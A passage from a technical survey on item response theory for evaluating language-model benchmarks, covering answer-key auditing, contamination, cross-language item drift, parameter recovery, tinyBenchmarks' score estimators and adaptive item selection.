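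The floor improves AIC only on HarmBench, and BIC never prefers it. The ceiling never helps. Some of these comparisons reflect problems with the fitting as well as with the formula. On AdvBench, for instance, the 3PL's AIC is worse than the 2PL's by more than the 1,040 penalty for its extra parameters, so its fit reached a lower likelihood than the 2PL's, even though the 2PL is a special case of the 3PL. The priors on the floor may also have contributed.

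This comparison can't show whether multiple-choice benchmarks need a floor, because the safety benchmarks mostly require free-text answers, where a random guess has no fixed chance of success. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that the floor on HarmBench comes from a lenient judge. The floor on a four-option item also isn't always 0.25, since a tempting wrong option can make weak language models score below chance. In the audit described next, fixing the floor at the chance level worsened the results more than any other change to the limits on the item parameters.

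### The answer key is right

If a question's answer key is wrong, a strong language model loses a mark for giving the right answer. On a single ability scale, the probability of being marked correct then falls as ability rises, so the question gets a negative discrimination.

Land and Bikel turned this into a method for finding errors in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They collected answers from 114 language models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks and removed items without a clear majority answer or on which all the generative models agreed. First they estimated one ability per language model from the items whose marks agreed with overall accuracy. Then they held the abilities fixed and fitted a 4PL to each item twice, once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0. Their indicator is the difference between the average log-likelihoods:

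Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1).

When the ceiling is 0, the curve falls from c for weak language models towards 0 for strong ones, so a positive Δℓ means that stronger language models are less likely to match the answer key.

The indicator was positive for 874 items, about 5% of those fitted. Of these, 81% had a wrong or debatable key, compared with 3% of the other items. Excluding debatable items, 95% of the top 200 had a wrong key. Ranking items by low discrimination in a plain 2PL was just as precise for its own top 100, but its precision fell to 72.5% for the top 200. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten best language models disagree with the key, reached 91.5%. So most of the signal comes from strong language models disagreeing with the key, and the response model adds a modest improvement.

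These percentages measure agreement with GPT-5.4, which compared several strong language models' judgements of each key. Land and Bikel also reviewed the top items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 caught many errors but sometimes accepted a key they considered debatable. Some errors had spread between benchmarks. Those in GSM8K, for example, reappeared in later benchmarks, sometimes in many generated variants of one question, which also breaks local independence.

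If weak language models guess and strong ones all choose the same plausible wrong answer, the marks look the same as they would if the answer key were wrong. The method can't distinguish these cases, so Land and Bikel treat a high Δℓ as a reason to check the question by hand.

### Item parameters are the same for every language model

The formula gives each item one α and one β, which are the same for every language model. If two language models have the same abilities but different chances of answering an item correctly, the item shows what psychometricians call differential item functioning. The obvious cause here is contamination, since a language model that was trained on the item may be more likely to answer it correctly than an equally able one that wasn't.

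Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, first tried to sort language models by whether their training ended before a benchmark came out. This failed because almost no models were old enough to use for comparison. In one set of 12 language models, nine of 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to be certain that it had not trained on the benchmark.

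They then compared the original wording of each item with a paraphrase, reasoning that memorising helps only with the original. They checked this measure on versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on test questions. The gap between original and paraphrase was 0.187 larger in these versions than in the clean Llama 2, and 0.012 smaller in versions trained only on the legitimate training questions.

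The researchers fitted a Rasch model to each of the two wordings, using 47 public language models on four benchmarks. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no language model moved more than three places. In simulations, the ranking changed noticeably only when half the language models gained about 0.16 on half the items. The median gain among the public language models was zero, and only Qwen1.5-110B-Chat gained that much, on GSM8K.

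This is reassuring about rankings in that group, but the group includes no language model newer than Llama 3. Paraphrasing items also can't detect a language model that trained on the paraphrases, although comparison with newly written items did detect this. The item parameters can also be wrong even when the ranking is stable. If every language model used for calibration has memorised an item, the item's β will be too low, and a new language model that hasn't memorised it will get too low an ability estimate when scored with that β.

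Prompts cause a similar problem. Jo and Wilson add a term s(x) to the chance of success to represent the effect of an item's phrasing x, and assume that this term averages to zero over all natural phrasings. A benchmark usually has only one phrasing per question, and the same people or programs wrote all of them. If a language model handles their style badly, its chance of success drops a little on every item. This lowers its estimated ability without leaving an unusual pattern that a test such as Q3 could detect. Testing several phrasings of each question would expose the problem, but would require more test runs.

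Translating a benchmark changes its items. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) ran about 100 language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on two translated benchmarks, MGSM (250 mathematics problems in 11 languages) and Global MMLU (400 questions in seven languages). They fitted one-, two- and three-parameter versions of the item response model separately for each language, then compared the item rankings between pairs of languages.

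| Item parameter | MGSM | Global MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difficulty (1PL) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Guessing floor (3PL) | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination | about 0.10 | about 0.10 |

Item difficulty carried over moderately well between languages, especially related ones, but discrimination barely carried over. When Dhar and colleagues fitted two halves of their language models separately, the parameters agreed well within each language, which suggests that the instability is not just estimation noise. It matters when someone uses one language's parameters to shorten the benchmark in another. On Global MMLU, choosing half the items with a Rasch model gave a rank correlation of 0.88 with the full benchmark in the other language, compared with 0.78 for a 2PL. On MGSM, the 2PL did slightly better, with 0.96 compared with 0.95.

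The researchers also set aside the most stable quarter of items as a reference and tested each remaining item against its English version, after allowing for the overall difficulty of the language. On average, 48% of the tested items in MGSM and 32% in Global MMLU had shifted significantly, which is about 36% and 24% of all items.

The contamination, translation and answer-key studies all used a single ability, so they are limited evidence about the multidimensional model. Suppose Alder and Birch have the same overall ability, but Alder is better at mathematics. Alder is then more likely to solve the equation, and in a one-ability test the item would appear to favour language models like Alder. With two abilities, the same α and β describe the item for both of them. Some of the reported instability may therefore come from leaving out an ability. Memorised questions and faulty keys would still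 cause instability, because neither depends on a general skill.

### Language models are independent draws from one population

Most fitting methods treat the language models, which form the rows of the response matrix, as independent draws from a population, but real collections contain large families of related models. Krumdick and colleagues note that most of the thousands of entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are adaptations of a small set of base models. Of the 192 language models in the safety study, 36 came from Alibaba's Qwen family. Two entries in that study with different names seem to have been the same system, because their answers differed from each other on 8.0–9.4% of items, while each entry's answers differed from its own earlier ones on 10.0–10.2%.

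Relatives repeat each other's mistakes, so they add less information than their number suggests. For an average, such as the share of language models that get an item right, families of m members whose marks have correlation ρ multiply the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 400 language models in 20 families of 20 and a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the variance is inflated by a factor of 10.5. The 400 rows are then worth about 38 independent ones, and the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of more than three. AIC, BIC and the likelihood-ratio test also assume independent rows, so they overstate the evidence for extra parameters.

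Families of related language models affect the estimates as well as their precision. If a popular base model gets an item wrong, that item will look harder with each new fine-tune of the model added to the collection. Tests on held-out language models also become too easy if a close relative stays in the calibration set. Land and Bikel limited the problem by choosing language models so that no two had marks with a correlation of 0.8 or more. The highest remaining correlation was 0.78, and they accept that their 114 rows are still equivalent to fewer than 114 independent ones. The usual assumption that abilities are normally distributed is a separate source of estimation error.

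### One run stands for a stable probability

A predicted chance of 0.7 can mean that a language model would succeed on an item in 70% of attempts, or that about 70% of all the language model and item pairs with that prediction are successes. The second can be true when the first is false. At temperature zero, for example, a language model might give the same answer to an item every time, so that its real chance of success is 0 or 1. Most response matrices contain only one attempt per language model and item, which isn't enough to distinguish the two meanings.

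Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated some of their runs, again through the online service. The typical system's mark changed on 2.8% of items in Do-Not-Answer, where a classifier marks the answers, and on 25% in TruthfulQA, where the mark depends on whether a similarity score passes a threshold. A small change in wording can therefore reverse a TruthfulQA mark. If each attempt at an item succeeds with probability p, two attempts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The rate would be 25% if p were either 0.85 or 0.15 for every item, and 2.8% if p were either 0.986 or 0.014.

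Repeated runs only help if the system stays the same. One system's marks on TruthfulQA changed on 33.6% of items over two months, far more than its normal variation of 2.0%. Its behaviour had changed under the same name, so an ability estimate for such a service should include a date.

*Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) tests whether different language models share the random variation between runs. Eight language models classified each of 20 prompts 100 times. Their answers to a given prompt varied independently, and only one prompt failed a test of joint independence, as expected by chance. Their answers were correlated across prompts because some prompts are harder for all of them. The test is small, with only 20 prompts from one safety dataset, but it supports treating run-to-run variation as separate noise for each language model.

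### Ability is not accuracy

Even if all the assumptions hold, an ability and an accuracy measure different things. An accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, while an ability is a parameter in a theory about how answers arise and would have a different value under a different theory. Alder and Birch each answered two of the first four items correctly, but the 2PL gave them abilities of 0.45 and −0.45. Jo and Wilson argue that researchers often move from one quantity to the other without saying so.

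Someone who wants to know how often a language model will be right on questions like these has good reason to prefer accuracy, which is easy to interpret and needs no response model. The 2PL weights each item by how well it separates the other language models in the calibration set. If the analyst adds language models to that set and refits the 2PL, Alder's lead over Birch could shrink or disappear, even though neither has answered another question.

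Li, Tang and colleagues think ability should be the main result, with a percentage beside it for convenience. They argue that an average changes with the mix of easy and hard items, which an ability takes into account. They also object that equal steps in accuracy don't mean equal progress. In log-odds, going from 50% to 52% is a step of 0.08, while going from 98% to 99% is 0.70.

Other parts of their case are weaker. They write that average scores give no measure of uncertainty, but the standard error of an average is easy to calculate. They also note that memorised items inflate accuracy, but those items inflate the ability estimate too, because it is calculated from the same marks. An ability estimate accounts for the mix of items only as far as the item parameters are right, so this advantage over an average score depends on the assumptions in this section.

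Krumdick and colleagues defend ability estimates by their purpose. Most people who run MMLU want to know how the language model will do on other work that needs the same abilities, and few care about the multiple-choice questions themselves. By this standard, an ability estimate is good if it predicts performance on tasks the language model hasn't yet attempted. The dispute is therefore partly testable, because we can compare how well ability estimates and accuracy predict that performance.

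Jo and Wilson reply to defenders of plain accuracy that an average also rests on a theory, since it treats every item as equally informative. They don't claim that one theory is correct. When they tested seven open language models on eight tasks, accuracy and ability gave mostly the same ranking. Estimates of separate skills depended more on the theory. One version attributed poor results in film recommendation to weak social reasoning. Another, which allowed for missing world knowledge, gave the same language models markedly higher scores for social reasoning.

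## Whether the parameters can be recovered: simulations and split samples

Even if every assumption in the previous section held exactly, the estimated abilities and item parameters would contain errors because they come from a limited number of answers. Researchers cannot measure these errors directly because they do not know the true values for real language models. Instead, they either simulate answers from parameters they have chosen, or divide the language models into two groups and check whether both groups give the same estimates.

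### How a recovery study works

In a recovery study, the researcher starts from abilities and item parameters that they treat as true. They simulate each mark as 1 with probability σ(α·θ − β) and 0 otherwise, fit the response model to the resulting matrix, and compare the estimates with the true values. Repeating this with fresh draws shows how much the estimates vary by chance.

The "true" values in a simulation often come from a fit to real data. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) does this with a one-ability model in which the test-takers are language models that grade short answers. It simulates a new table of right and wrong grades from the fitted parameters, refits the model, and reports the correlation between the two sets of parameters and the typical size of the error. This tends to make recovery look easier than it is,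 because fitted values contain noise and so are more spread out than the real ones. If the original fit overestimated an item's discrimination as 3, the simulated answers are generated with a discrimination of 3, which makes the item easy to tell from the others.

The two sets of numbers need a common scale before anyone can compare them. With one ability, the analyst shifts and stretches the estimates until their mean and standard deviation match those of the true values. With several abilities, correct estimates can still look wrong because the fit has rotated the axes, as when the equation's discriminations changed from (1.5, 0) to (1.06, −1.06) in the earlier example. The analyst therefore looks for the rotation R that minimises

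Σ ‖Rα̂ − α‖²,

where α̂ is the estimate and the sum runs over the items. Whatever remains is error.

Some measures of agreement do not detect errors of scale. If every estimated discrimination is twice its true value, the correlation between the estimated and true values is still 1. So is the congruence coefficient, which is the cosine of the angle between two columns of discriminations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report a congruence of 1.000 between the discriminations estimated by their multidimensional program and by an independent package, on simulated data with two abilities. This is good evidence that their code works, but it does not measure how close either set of estimates is to the true values.

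A recovery study measures an estimator's error when the response model is correct. It doesn't test whether real language models follow that response model, because the simulated answers are generated from it.

### A favourable case

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* shows how well ability can be recovered. It simulates four evaluations from a 2PL and ranks the systems in each by average score and by estimated ability. In three of the evaluations, some systems are tested on only the easy items and others on only the hard ones. The last two columns give each ranking's rank correlation with the true ranking, averaged over 20 runs.

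| Simulated evaluation | Systems × items | Trials per pair | Pairs observed | Average score | 2PL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models on GLUE tasks | 12 × 8 | 500 | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drugs in hospitals | 10 × 6 | 200 | 65% | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving systems | 10 × 6 | 1,000 | 60% | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 8 × 6 | 500 | 67% | 0.809 | 1.000 |

A mediocre drug that only hospitals with mild cases try ranks sixth by average success, although its true rank is ninth. Across a further 150 combinations of missing data and difficulty range, the 2PL's mean correlation never fell below 0.993.

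The simulation fairly demonstrates that a 2PL can correct for uneven difficulty, but its data are far more informative than a benchmark's. With 500 trials, the standard error of a success rate is about 0.02 at most, whereas a benchmark usually has only one trial, scored 0 or 1. The GLUE simulation also estimates only 28 parameters, from 96 accurately measured success rates. The paper does not claim that real evaluations follow a 2PL, and its results are little evidence of how well item parameters can be recovered for a benchmark with thousands of questions.

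### Simulations modelled on real benchmarks

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran a much larger study under more realistic conditions. They point out that psychometricians developed the standard estimation tools for human tests, which have many test-takers and relatively few items. AI benchmarks have fewer test-takers and far more items, and the language models' abilities may be skewed or clustered.

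The researchers simulated response matrices under three common response models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. They compared four estimators: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference, and the neural method behind PSN-IRT. The study covered 18,000 conditions. For each estimator, they examined whether it could finish, how it scaled, and how reliable its conclusions about rankings, predicted performance and items were.

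No kind of estimator did well in every setting. Classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and scalable ones could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when the set of language models was small or non-normal. Variational inference, which Maia Polo and colleagues use for *tinyBenchmarks*, is popular because it can handle large matrices, but a fit that finishes quickly and without errors can still have the wrong item parameters.

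Having few weak language models in the sample can make α hard to estimate precisely. Suppose 120 strong language models have an ability of 0.5 and 14 weak ones have an ability of −2. An item with α = 1 and β = −1 gives the strong group a 0.82 chance of success and the weak group a 0.27 chance. The estimate of α is the difference between the two groups' observed log-odds, divided by their difference in ability, 2.5. Its standard error is about 0.26, and most of that comes from the small number of weak language models. Testing 1,000 more strong ones would reduce the error only to 0.24, whereas testing 14 more weak ones would reduce it to 0.19. A collection that grows mainly by adding the latest releases may therefore gain little precision on its easier items.

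The warning from Jiang and colleagues should apply at least as strongly to the multidimensional model. The 2PL is the special case in which all but one of an item's discriminations are zero and the analyst knows this in advance. The multidimensional model has to estimate the other discriminations from the same answers, which adds error. Adding abilities can correct a poor fit caused by having too few of them, but it can't make up for a shortage of language models.

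### Eleven parameters from 296 answers

Maia Polo and colleagues fitted their item response model to 296 (75%) of their 395 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, so each item has only 296 answers. With ten abilities, each item has eleven parameters (ten discriminations and a difficulty), or about 27 answers per parameter.

These answers are also less informative when most of the language models get an item right. If 95% do, only about 15 models get it wrong, and the eleven parameters depend heavily on which 15. A mark with a predicted chance of 0.95 contributes p(1 − p) = 0.0475 to the information about the item, less than a fifth of the 0.25 contributed by a mark with a predicted chance of 0.5.

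The same formula gives a rough idea of the errors. Take an item that depends on one ability only, with α = (1, 0, …, 0) and β = 0, and assume that the abilities are independent, normally distributed and known exactly. The average of p(1 − p) is then 0.207, and with N language models each of the discriminations whose true value is zero has a standard error of

1/√(0.207N).

For N = 296 this error is 0.13. One error of that size is tolerable, but with ten abilities there are nine, at right angles to each other, and their combined length is typically √9 × 0.13, or 0.38. The estimated arrow therefore points about 21 degrees away from the true one. The table repeats the calculation for the other benchmarks in *tinyBenchmarks*.

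| | Language models for fitting | Answers per item parameter, 2 abilities | Answers per item parameter, 10 abilities | Error in direction, 2 abilities | Error in direction, 10 abilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 296 | 99 | 27 | 7° | 21° |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 75 | 25 | 6.8 | 14° | 37° |
| HELM Lite | about 27 | 9 | 2.5 | 23° | 52° |

The bottom row is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes a large sample. Most of the simplifications also make the error look smaller than it would be in practice. Real abilities are correlated, which makes their effects harder to separate, and real language models come in families, so they are not independent. If the 296 models provided only as much information as 100 independent ones, the error with ten abilities would be 33 degrees instead of 21. A good prior reduces the error. So does a more discriminating item,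 because its arrow is longer and the same noise turns it less.

Such errors matter less for predictions than for interpretation. In this example, the errors in the item parameters change the predicted log-odds for a typical language model by about 0.43 with ten abilities and 0.20 with one. These changes move a predicted probability of a correct answer from 0.5 by roughly 0.11 and 0.05, respectively. Many of these errors cancel over a whole benchmark, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know which abilities a particular question requires.

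Psychometricians usually test multidimensional estimators under conditions very different from those of language-model benchmarks. *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (2026) simulates 2, 6 or 10 abilities with normal, multimodal and heavy-tailed distributions, which would be worth studying for language models too. But it has 2,000 test-takers and only 20 or 50 items. With ten abilities, there are about 182 answers per item parameter, nearly seven times as many as on the Open LLM Leaderboard, while each test-taker's ten abilities are estimated from at most 50 answers. It also uses one anchor item per ability to fix the axes. Good recovery of the item parameters in that setting would not carry over to 296 language models.

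A simulation by Bergner and colleagues shows that a model can predict answers well without recovering the true parameters. They generated answers from 1,000 test-takers to 60 items, using three abilities, with each item depending on only one of them. Someone who knew all the true parameters would predict 76.64% of the marks correctly, because the rest is chance. They fitted versions with 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9 abilities, and the multidimensional versions came close to that limit. The version with six abilities can't have recovered the true parameters, because the data were generated with three, but it still predicted nearly as well as someone who knew them would.

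### The luckiest discriminations

Splitting the language models into two groups tests the estimates on real answers. In the split-half test on safety benchmarks described earlier, each half had about 85 language models. Without priors, the 25 AdvBench items (out of 520) with the highest discriminations in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half. With priors, the figure was 68%.

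An item's discrimination estimate can be high because the item discriminates well or because of chance variation in this half of the language models. Choosing the highest estimates selects for both, but the chance part doesn't carry over to the other half. Suppose every AdvBench item had a true discrimination of 1, and the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.5 around it. The 25 highest of the 520 estimates would average about 2.04. In the other half, the same items would average 1, so they would keep 49% of their apparent discrimination even though no item was better than any other. If the true values also varied, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the top 25 would average 2.47 in the first half and keep 70% of that in the other.

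The real figure without priors, 28%, is lower than in either example because an item that separates the language models perfectly has no finite best-fitting discrimination. This can happen when 84 of 85 language models pass an item and the one that fails has the lowest ability. In the other half, the one that fails may have middling ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that fits without priors reached the iteration limit on most of their benchmarks.

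These errors matter when someone uses discrimination to choose items for a short test. An item's information about ability is a²p(1 − p), where a is its discrimination and p is the probability of success. When p is 0.5, an item whose discrimination falls to 28% of its first estimate gives only about 8% of the information calculated from that estimate, and one that falls to 68% gives 46%.

Retention improved with priors, but a high retention rate doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate. An extremely strong prior would give every item the same discrimination in both halves, and retention would be 100%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the discriminations unchanged, so this can't fully explain the improvement, but priors have the most effect on the top 25 items. Random halves also contain language models from the same families, which makes them agree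 more than two independent collections would. The final fit uses all the language models, so its estimates should be steadier than those from either half.

Difficulties are much more stable. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, fitted a 2PL to two random groups of 500 open language models, each with answers to all 14,042 MMLU items. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992. Since the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2.24, this implies a typical error of about 0.2 in each group's estimates.

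The wide spread of the difficulties is part of the reason for the high correlation. If the true values have variance τ² and the errors in each half have variance s², the expected correlation between the halves is

τ²/(τ² + s²).

A standard error of 0.2 gives a reliability of 0.99 for parameters with a standard deviation of 2.24, but only 0.86 for parameters with a standard deviation of 0.5. Discriminations usually vary less between items than difficulties do, so the same amount of noise lowers their reliability more.

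The 1,000 entries in this study come from a leaderboard with many near-copies. Paquin and Jain count 869 distinct checkpoints and only 50 combinations of base family and size. They consider this harmless for the item parameters, but it matters if the aim is to know how the items would behave with other language models. When copies of one system land in both halves, the halves agree partly because they contain the same answers. The agreement of 0.992 means that reshuffling this leaderboard hardly changes the difficulties, but different items might be hard for a new family of language models.

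The difference between the two kinds of parameter had a practical effect in a study of about 100 language models by Dhar and colleagues. Short tests chosen by Rasch difficulty preserved the models' rankings within each language on both benchmarks. Short tests based on the 2PL or 3PL did about as well on the mathematics problems but substantially worse on Global MMLU. Adding a parameter makes the response model more flexible, but it also adds a noisy estimate that can distort which questions are selected.

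### What richer answers would add

Adding language models reduces the errors in the item parameters slowly. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* simulates 25 to 1,000 test-takers and finds that, with at least 100, their uncertainty falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of test-takers. Halving the uncertainty therefore takes four times as many language models, or about 1,200 instead of 296. The uncertainty in the abilities falls in the same way with the number of items, and benchmarks have many items.

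The alternative is to get more information from each answer by using probabilities instead of marks. The researchers test this with 100 simulated language models and 100 items. All follow a 2PL with one ability, discriminations between 0.5 and 2, and difficulties between −2 and 2. Each language model answers each item five times, and the researchers repeat the whole simulation 100 times. Probabilities alone gave the most accurate estimates, and marks alone gave the least accurate. Collecting both from every language model gave less accurate estimates than collecting only the probabilities, because the method weights both equally.

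The size of the gain depends on how noisy the simulated probabilities are. At an average of 0.5, the paper gives them a variance of 0.0121, while a mark has 0.25, about 21 times as much. With equal weights, the variance of an item's estimate is roughly proportional to the sum of the separate variances divided by the square of the number of language models. Ignoring errors in the abilities, that gives these values relative to 100 language models with marks:

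| Language models in the fit | Relative variance |
| --- | --- |
| 100 with marks | 1.00 |
| 200 with marks | 0.50 |
| 100 with marks, 50 with probabilities | 0.46 |
| 100 with probabilities | 0.05 |
| 100 with probabilities, 100 with marks | 0.26 |
| 100 with probabilities, 1,000 with marks | 0.08 |

This agrees with the simulation results described earlier. Weighting each observation by its precision would keep added marks from making the estimates worse.

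The assumed variance is probably much too small for real language models. The paper bases it on how much a probability changes across repeats of the same query, citing measurements where the standard deviation was nearly always below 0.05. But the variance must also cover differences between language models of equal ability. A model that has learned a wrong date may give the correct option a probability of 0.1 every time, while an equally able model gives it 0.9. Repeating the query would show almost no noise in either case, yet both probabilities are 0.4 away from a prediction of 0.5. The simulations leave out such differences, so the factor of 21 is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

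Repeated queries have the same limitation. Five attempts by one language model give a better estimate of its chance of answering an item correctly, but they are still evidence about only one model. Estimating an item's eleven parameters requires answers from models with many different combinations of abilities.

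## Predicting answers that were not observed

Researchers test a response model's predictions by hiding some marks, fitting the response model to the rest and comparing its predictions with the hidden marks. The test's difficulty depends on which marks they hide.

| Hidden marks | Evidence about the language model's abilities | Practical use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scattered marks of language models in the calibration set | Nearly all of its marks | Filling gaps in a response matrix |
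| Most marks of a new language model on a benchmark | Its marks on a small part of that benchmark | Shortening the benchmark |
| All marks of a new language model on some tasks | Its marks on other tasks | Forecasting results on tasks it hasn't attempted |

In all three tests, other language models have already answered the hidden items, so α and β are available. The response model cannot predict marks on an item that no language model has answered.

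Scattered missing marks are the easiest to predict, because each language model's abilities can be estimated from thousands of other marks. The held-out log loss that Luo and colleagues reported for BBH comes from this kind of test. Single marks are noisy even when the true chances of success are known, but averages vary much less. With a 0.7 chance of success on each of 1,000 items, the average mark has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Tests with new language models therefore usually compare predicted and actual averages.

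### Estimating a benchmark score from a few answers

In *tinyBenchmarks*, a new language model answers only a small set S of n items from a benchmark of J items. Its full score is the sum of all J marks divided by J. The marks in S are known, and the expected value of each remaining mark is its probability of being right. Replacing the unknown marks by their estimated probabilities p̂ gives the estimate that Maia Polo and colleagues call performance-IRT, or p-IRT:

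p-IRT = (1/J) [Σ u over the items in S + Σ p̂ over all other items].

To get p̂, they estimate θ from the n marks and put it into the response model's formula for every other item. If the benchmark has several parts, a single θ can be estimated from the answers to all of them.

Take a benchmark of 14,000 items, roughly the size of MMLU, and ignore the weights that make its subjects count equally. A new language model answers 100 items and gets 62 right. Its estimated abilities imply an average chance of 0.66 on the other 13,900. Then

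p-IRT = (62 + 13,900 × 0.66) / 14,000 = 0.6597.

The 100 marks make up only 0.7% of this total, so they affect the result almost entirely through θ. If the response model fits the language model poorly, the p-IRT estimate will be wrong, and testing a few hundred more items may not help much.

Maia Polo and colleagues choose the 100 items by sorting the benchmark's items into 100 groups with similar α and β, using a standard clustering algorithm called K-means. They then test the new language model on each group's anchor point, which is the item nearest the group's centre. The average of the marks on these items, weighted by each group's share of the benchmark, is another estimate of the score. This estimate doesn't use θ, but it is noisy when there are few anchor points.

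Their final method, generalised p-IRT or gp-IRT, mixes the two estimates:

gp-IRT = λ × (anchor average) + (1 − λ) × (p-IRT).

To choose λ, they assume that the anchor average has variance v but no bias, and that p-IRT has bias b but no variance. The expected squared error of the mixture is then λ²v + (1 − λ)²b², which is smallest at

λ = b² / (v + b²).

For n randomly chosen items, v would be σ²/n, where σ² is the typical variance of a language model's marks. For anchor points, they use a quarter of that, assuming that good anchors halve the standard deviation. To estimate b, they fit the response model to some of the calibration language models and estimate the abilities of the rest from half of the items. They then take b to be the average gap between predicted and actual scores on the other half.

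With σ² = 0.24, which corresponds to an accuracy of 60%, the formula gives these weights for the anchor average:

| Anchor points | Bias of 2 points | Bias of 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

If the anchor average in the example is 0.63 and the bias is 2 points, gp-IRT is 0.40 × 0.63 + 0.60 × 0.6597, or 0.648. Under the stated assumptions, its typical error is 1.5 points, compared with 2.4 for the anchor average and 2.0 for p-IRT.

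The formula assumes that p-IRT has no variance, so it tends to give p-IRT too much weight when there are few answers. The procedure measures b with abilities estimated from half of all the items, but a user of the short benchmark may have only 100 answers. Their estimate of θ will then have extra error, which the formula leaves out.

### The 2024 experiments

Maia Polo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing items: at random within each part of the benchmark, by clustering α and β, and by clustering the raw marks. They tried each with and without the gp-IRT adjustment. For the Open LLM Leaderboard, they calibrated on 75% of their 395 language models and tested on the other 25%, which were either a random sample or the newest models. HELM Lite had no release dates, so for the harder split they kept all the language models from one organisation together, in either the calibration set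 or the test set.

With 100 items from each part of a benchmark, the best strategies estimated the true score with an average error of about 2 points. That meant running 600 of about 29,000 items for the Open LLM Leaderboard, 100 of 14,000 for MMLU, 1,000 of 10,000 for HELM Lite and 100 of 805 for AlpacaEval 2.0. Estimates with the gp-IRT adjustment were always at least as accurate as estimates from the same items without it. For comparison, a random sample of 100 answers from a language model with 60% accuracy would give an average error of 3.9 points, and reducing that to 2 points would take about 380 answers.

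The errors were also fairly even across language models. In the random split on MMLU, only one of the 99 tested models had an error above 4 points, and that model had extremely low accuracy.

The results barely changed when the test set consisted of the newest language models. For those released between 30 December and 18 January, the average error on MMLU was 1.9 points. This is a weak test of how well the method works as models improve, because three weeks is a short time and many leaderboard entries are closely related.

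A separate test used 40 language models specialised in fields such as code, biology and finance. Their strengths are uneven, so they might answer only one of two items correctly where other language models usually get both right or both wrong. The prediction error rose noticeably for anchors chosen from raw marks and only slightly for anchors chosen from α and β. Using raw marks can group two items because the same language models happened to answer both correctly. The response model represents the pattern of answers with a few abilities, which filters out some of these coincidences.

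### Choosing informative items

*tinyBenchmarks* gives every language model the same items, whereas an adaptive test chooses each item based on the model's earlier answers. Hofmann and colleagues use an adaptive test that measures a single ability. They pick the unused item with the most Fisher information at the current ability estimate, run the language model on it, update the estimate and repeat until they reach the item limit.

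Fisher information, a²p(1 − p), is the earlier measure of an item's information about ability. An item with discrimination 2 and difficulty 0 gives 1.00 unit of information about a language model of ability 0, but only 0.07 about one of ability 2, which is nearly certain to get it right. A harder, less discriminating item, with discrimination 1 and difficulty 2, gives 0.10 about the weaker language model and 0.25 about the stronger one.

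Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated training run on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. As the model's ability rises, the most informative items change from very easy to very hard, so no fixed set of items suits the whole run.

Item selection can help more when the items differ more in discrimination. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) measures this variation by dividing the standard deviation of a benchmark's discriminations by their mean. The ratio is 0.97 for WMDP-Bio, 0.61 for HarmBench and 0.46 for SimpleSafety. Because information grows with the square of discrimination, an item two standard deviations above the mean gives up to 8.6 times as much information as an average item on WMDP-Bio, and up to 3.7 times as much on SimpleSafety. Some of the spread in discriminations will be estimation noise.

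With several abilities, an answer's information is the matrix p(1 − p)ααᵀ rather than a single number. Choosing items by the sum of the matrix's diagonal, p(1 − p)‖α‖², is simple but can lead to repeatedly choosing items that all measure the same ability.

Suppose the pool has many equations with α = (1.5, 0) and many capitals with α = (0, 1.4), and the new language model has an even chance of answering each correctly. An equation gives 0.56 units of total information and a capital 0.49, so the shortcut always picks equations. Starting from a variance of 1 for each ability, four equations reduce the mathematics variance to 0.31 and leave the facts variance at 1. Two equations and two capitals reduce them to 0.47 and 0.51. The treaty item depends equally on both abilities, and the variance of its predicted log-odds is 1.31 after four equations and 0.98 after two of each, so the mixed set predicts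 it better despite having less total information.

Krumdick and colleagues avoid the problem with a criterion called V-optimality, which chooses the item that most reduces the uncertainty of the predictions. Let C be the current covariance matrix of θ, and let M be the sum of ααᵀ over the items whose marks they want to predict. With w = p(1 − p), the score of a candidate item is

w αᵀCMCα / (1 + w αᵀCα).

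This score is the expected fall in the total variance of the target log-odds. If the only target is the treaty item, an equation item scores 0.36 and a capital item 0.33. After one equation item, another would score only 0.17, so the method switches to a capital item. The score also stays the same under any change of axes, whereas the diagonal sum changes when an ability scale is stretched.

### Predicting across tasks: the WILD study

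Krumdick and colleagues built the Wide-scale Item Level Dataset, or WILD, to test prediction on tasks that a language model hasn't attempted. Its 163 tasks come from 27 datasets and include mathematics, programming, finance, chemistry and reading comprehension. All 65 language models, from 26 organisations, answered all 109,564 items under the same evaluation software. The models range from small open systems with half a billion parameters to large commercial ones. The set excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

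Each of the 20 repetitions of the experiment had the same steps:

1. Choose 55 language models at random for calibration and keep 10 for testing.
2. Fit the response model to the answers of the 55 on all tasks.
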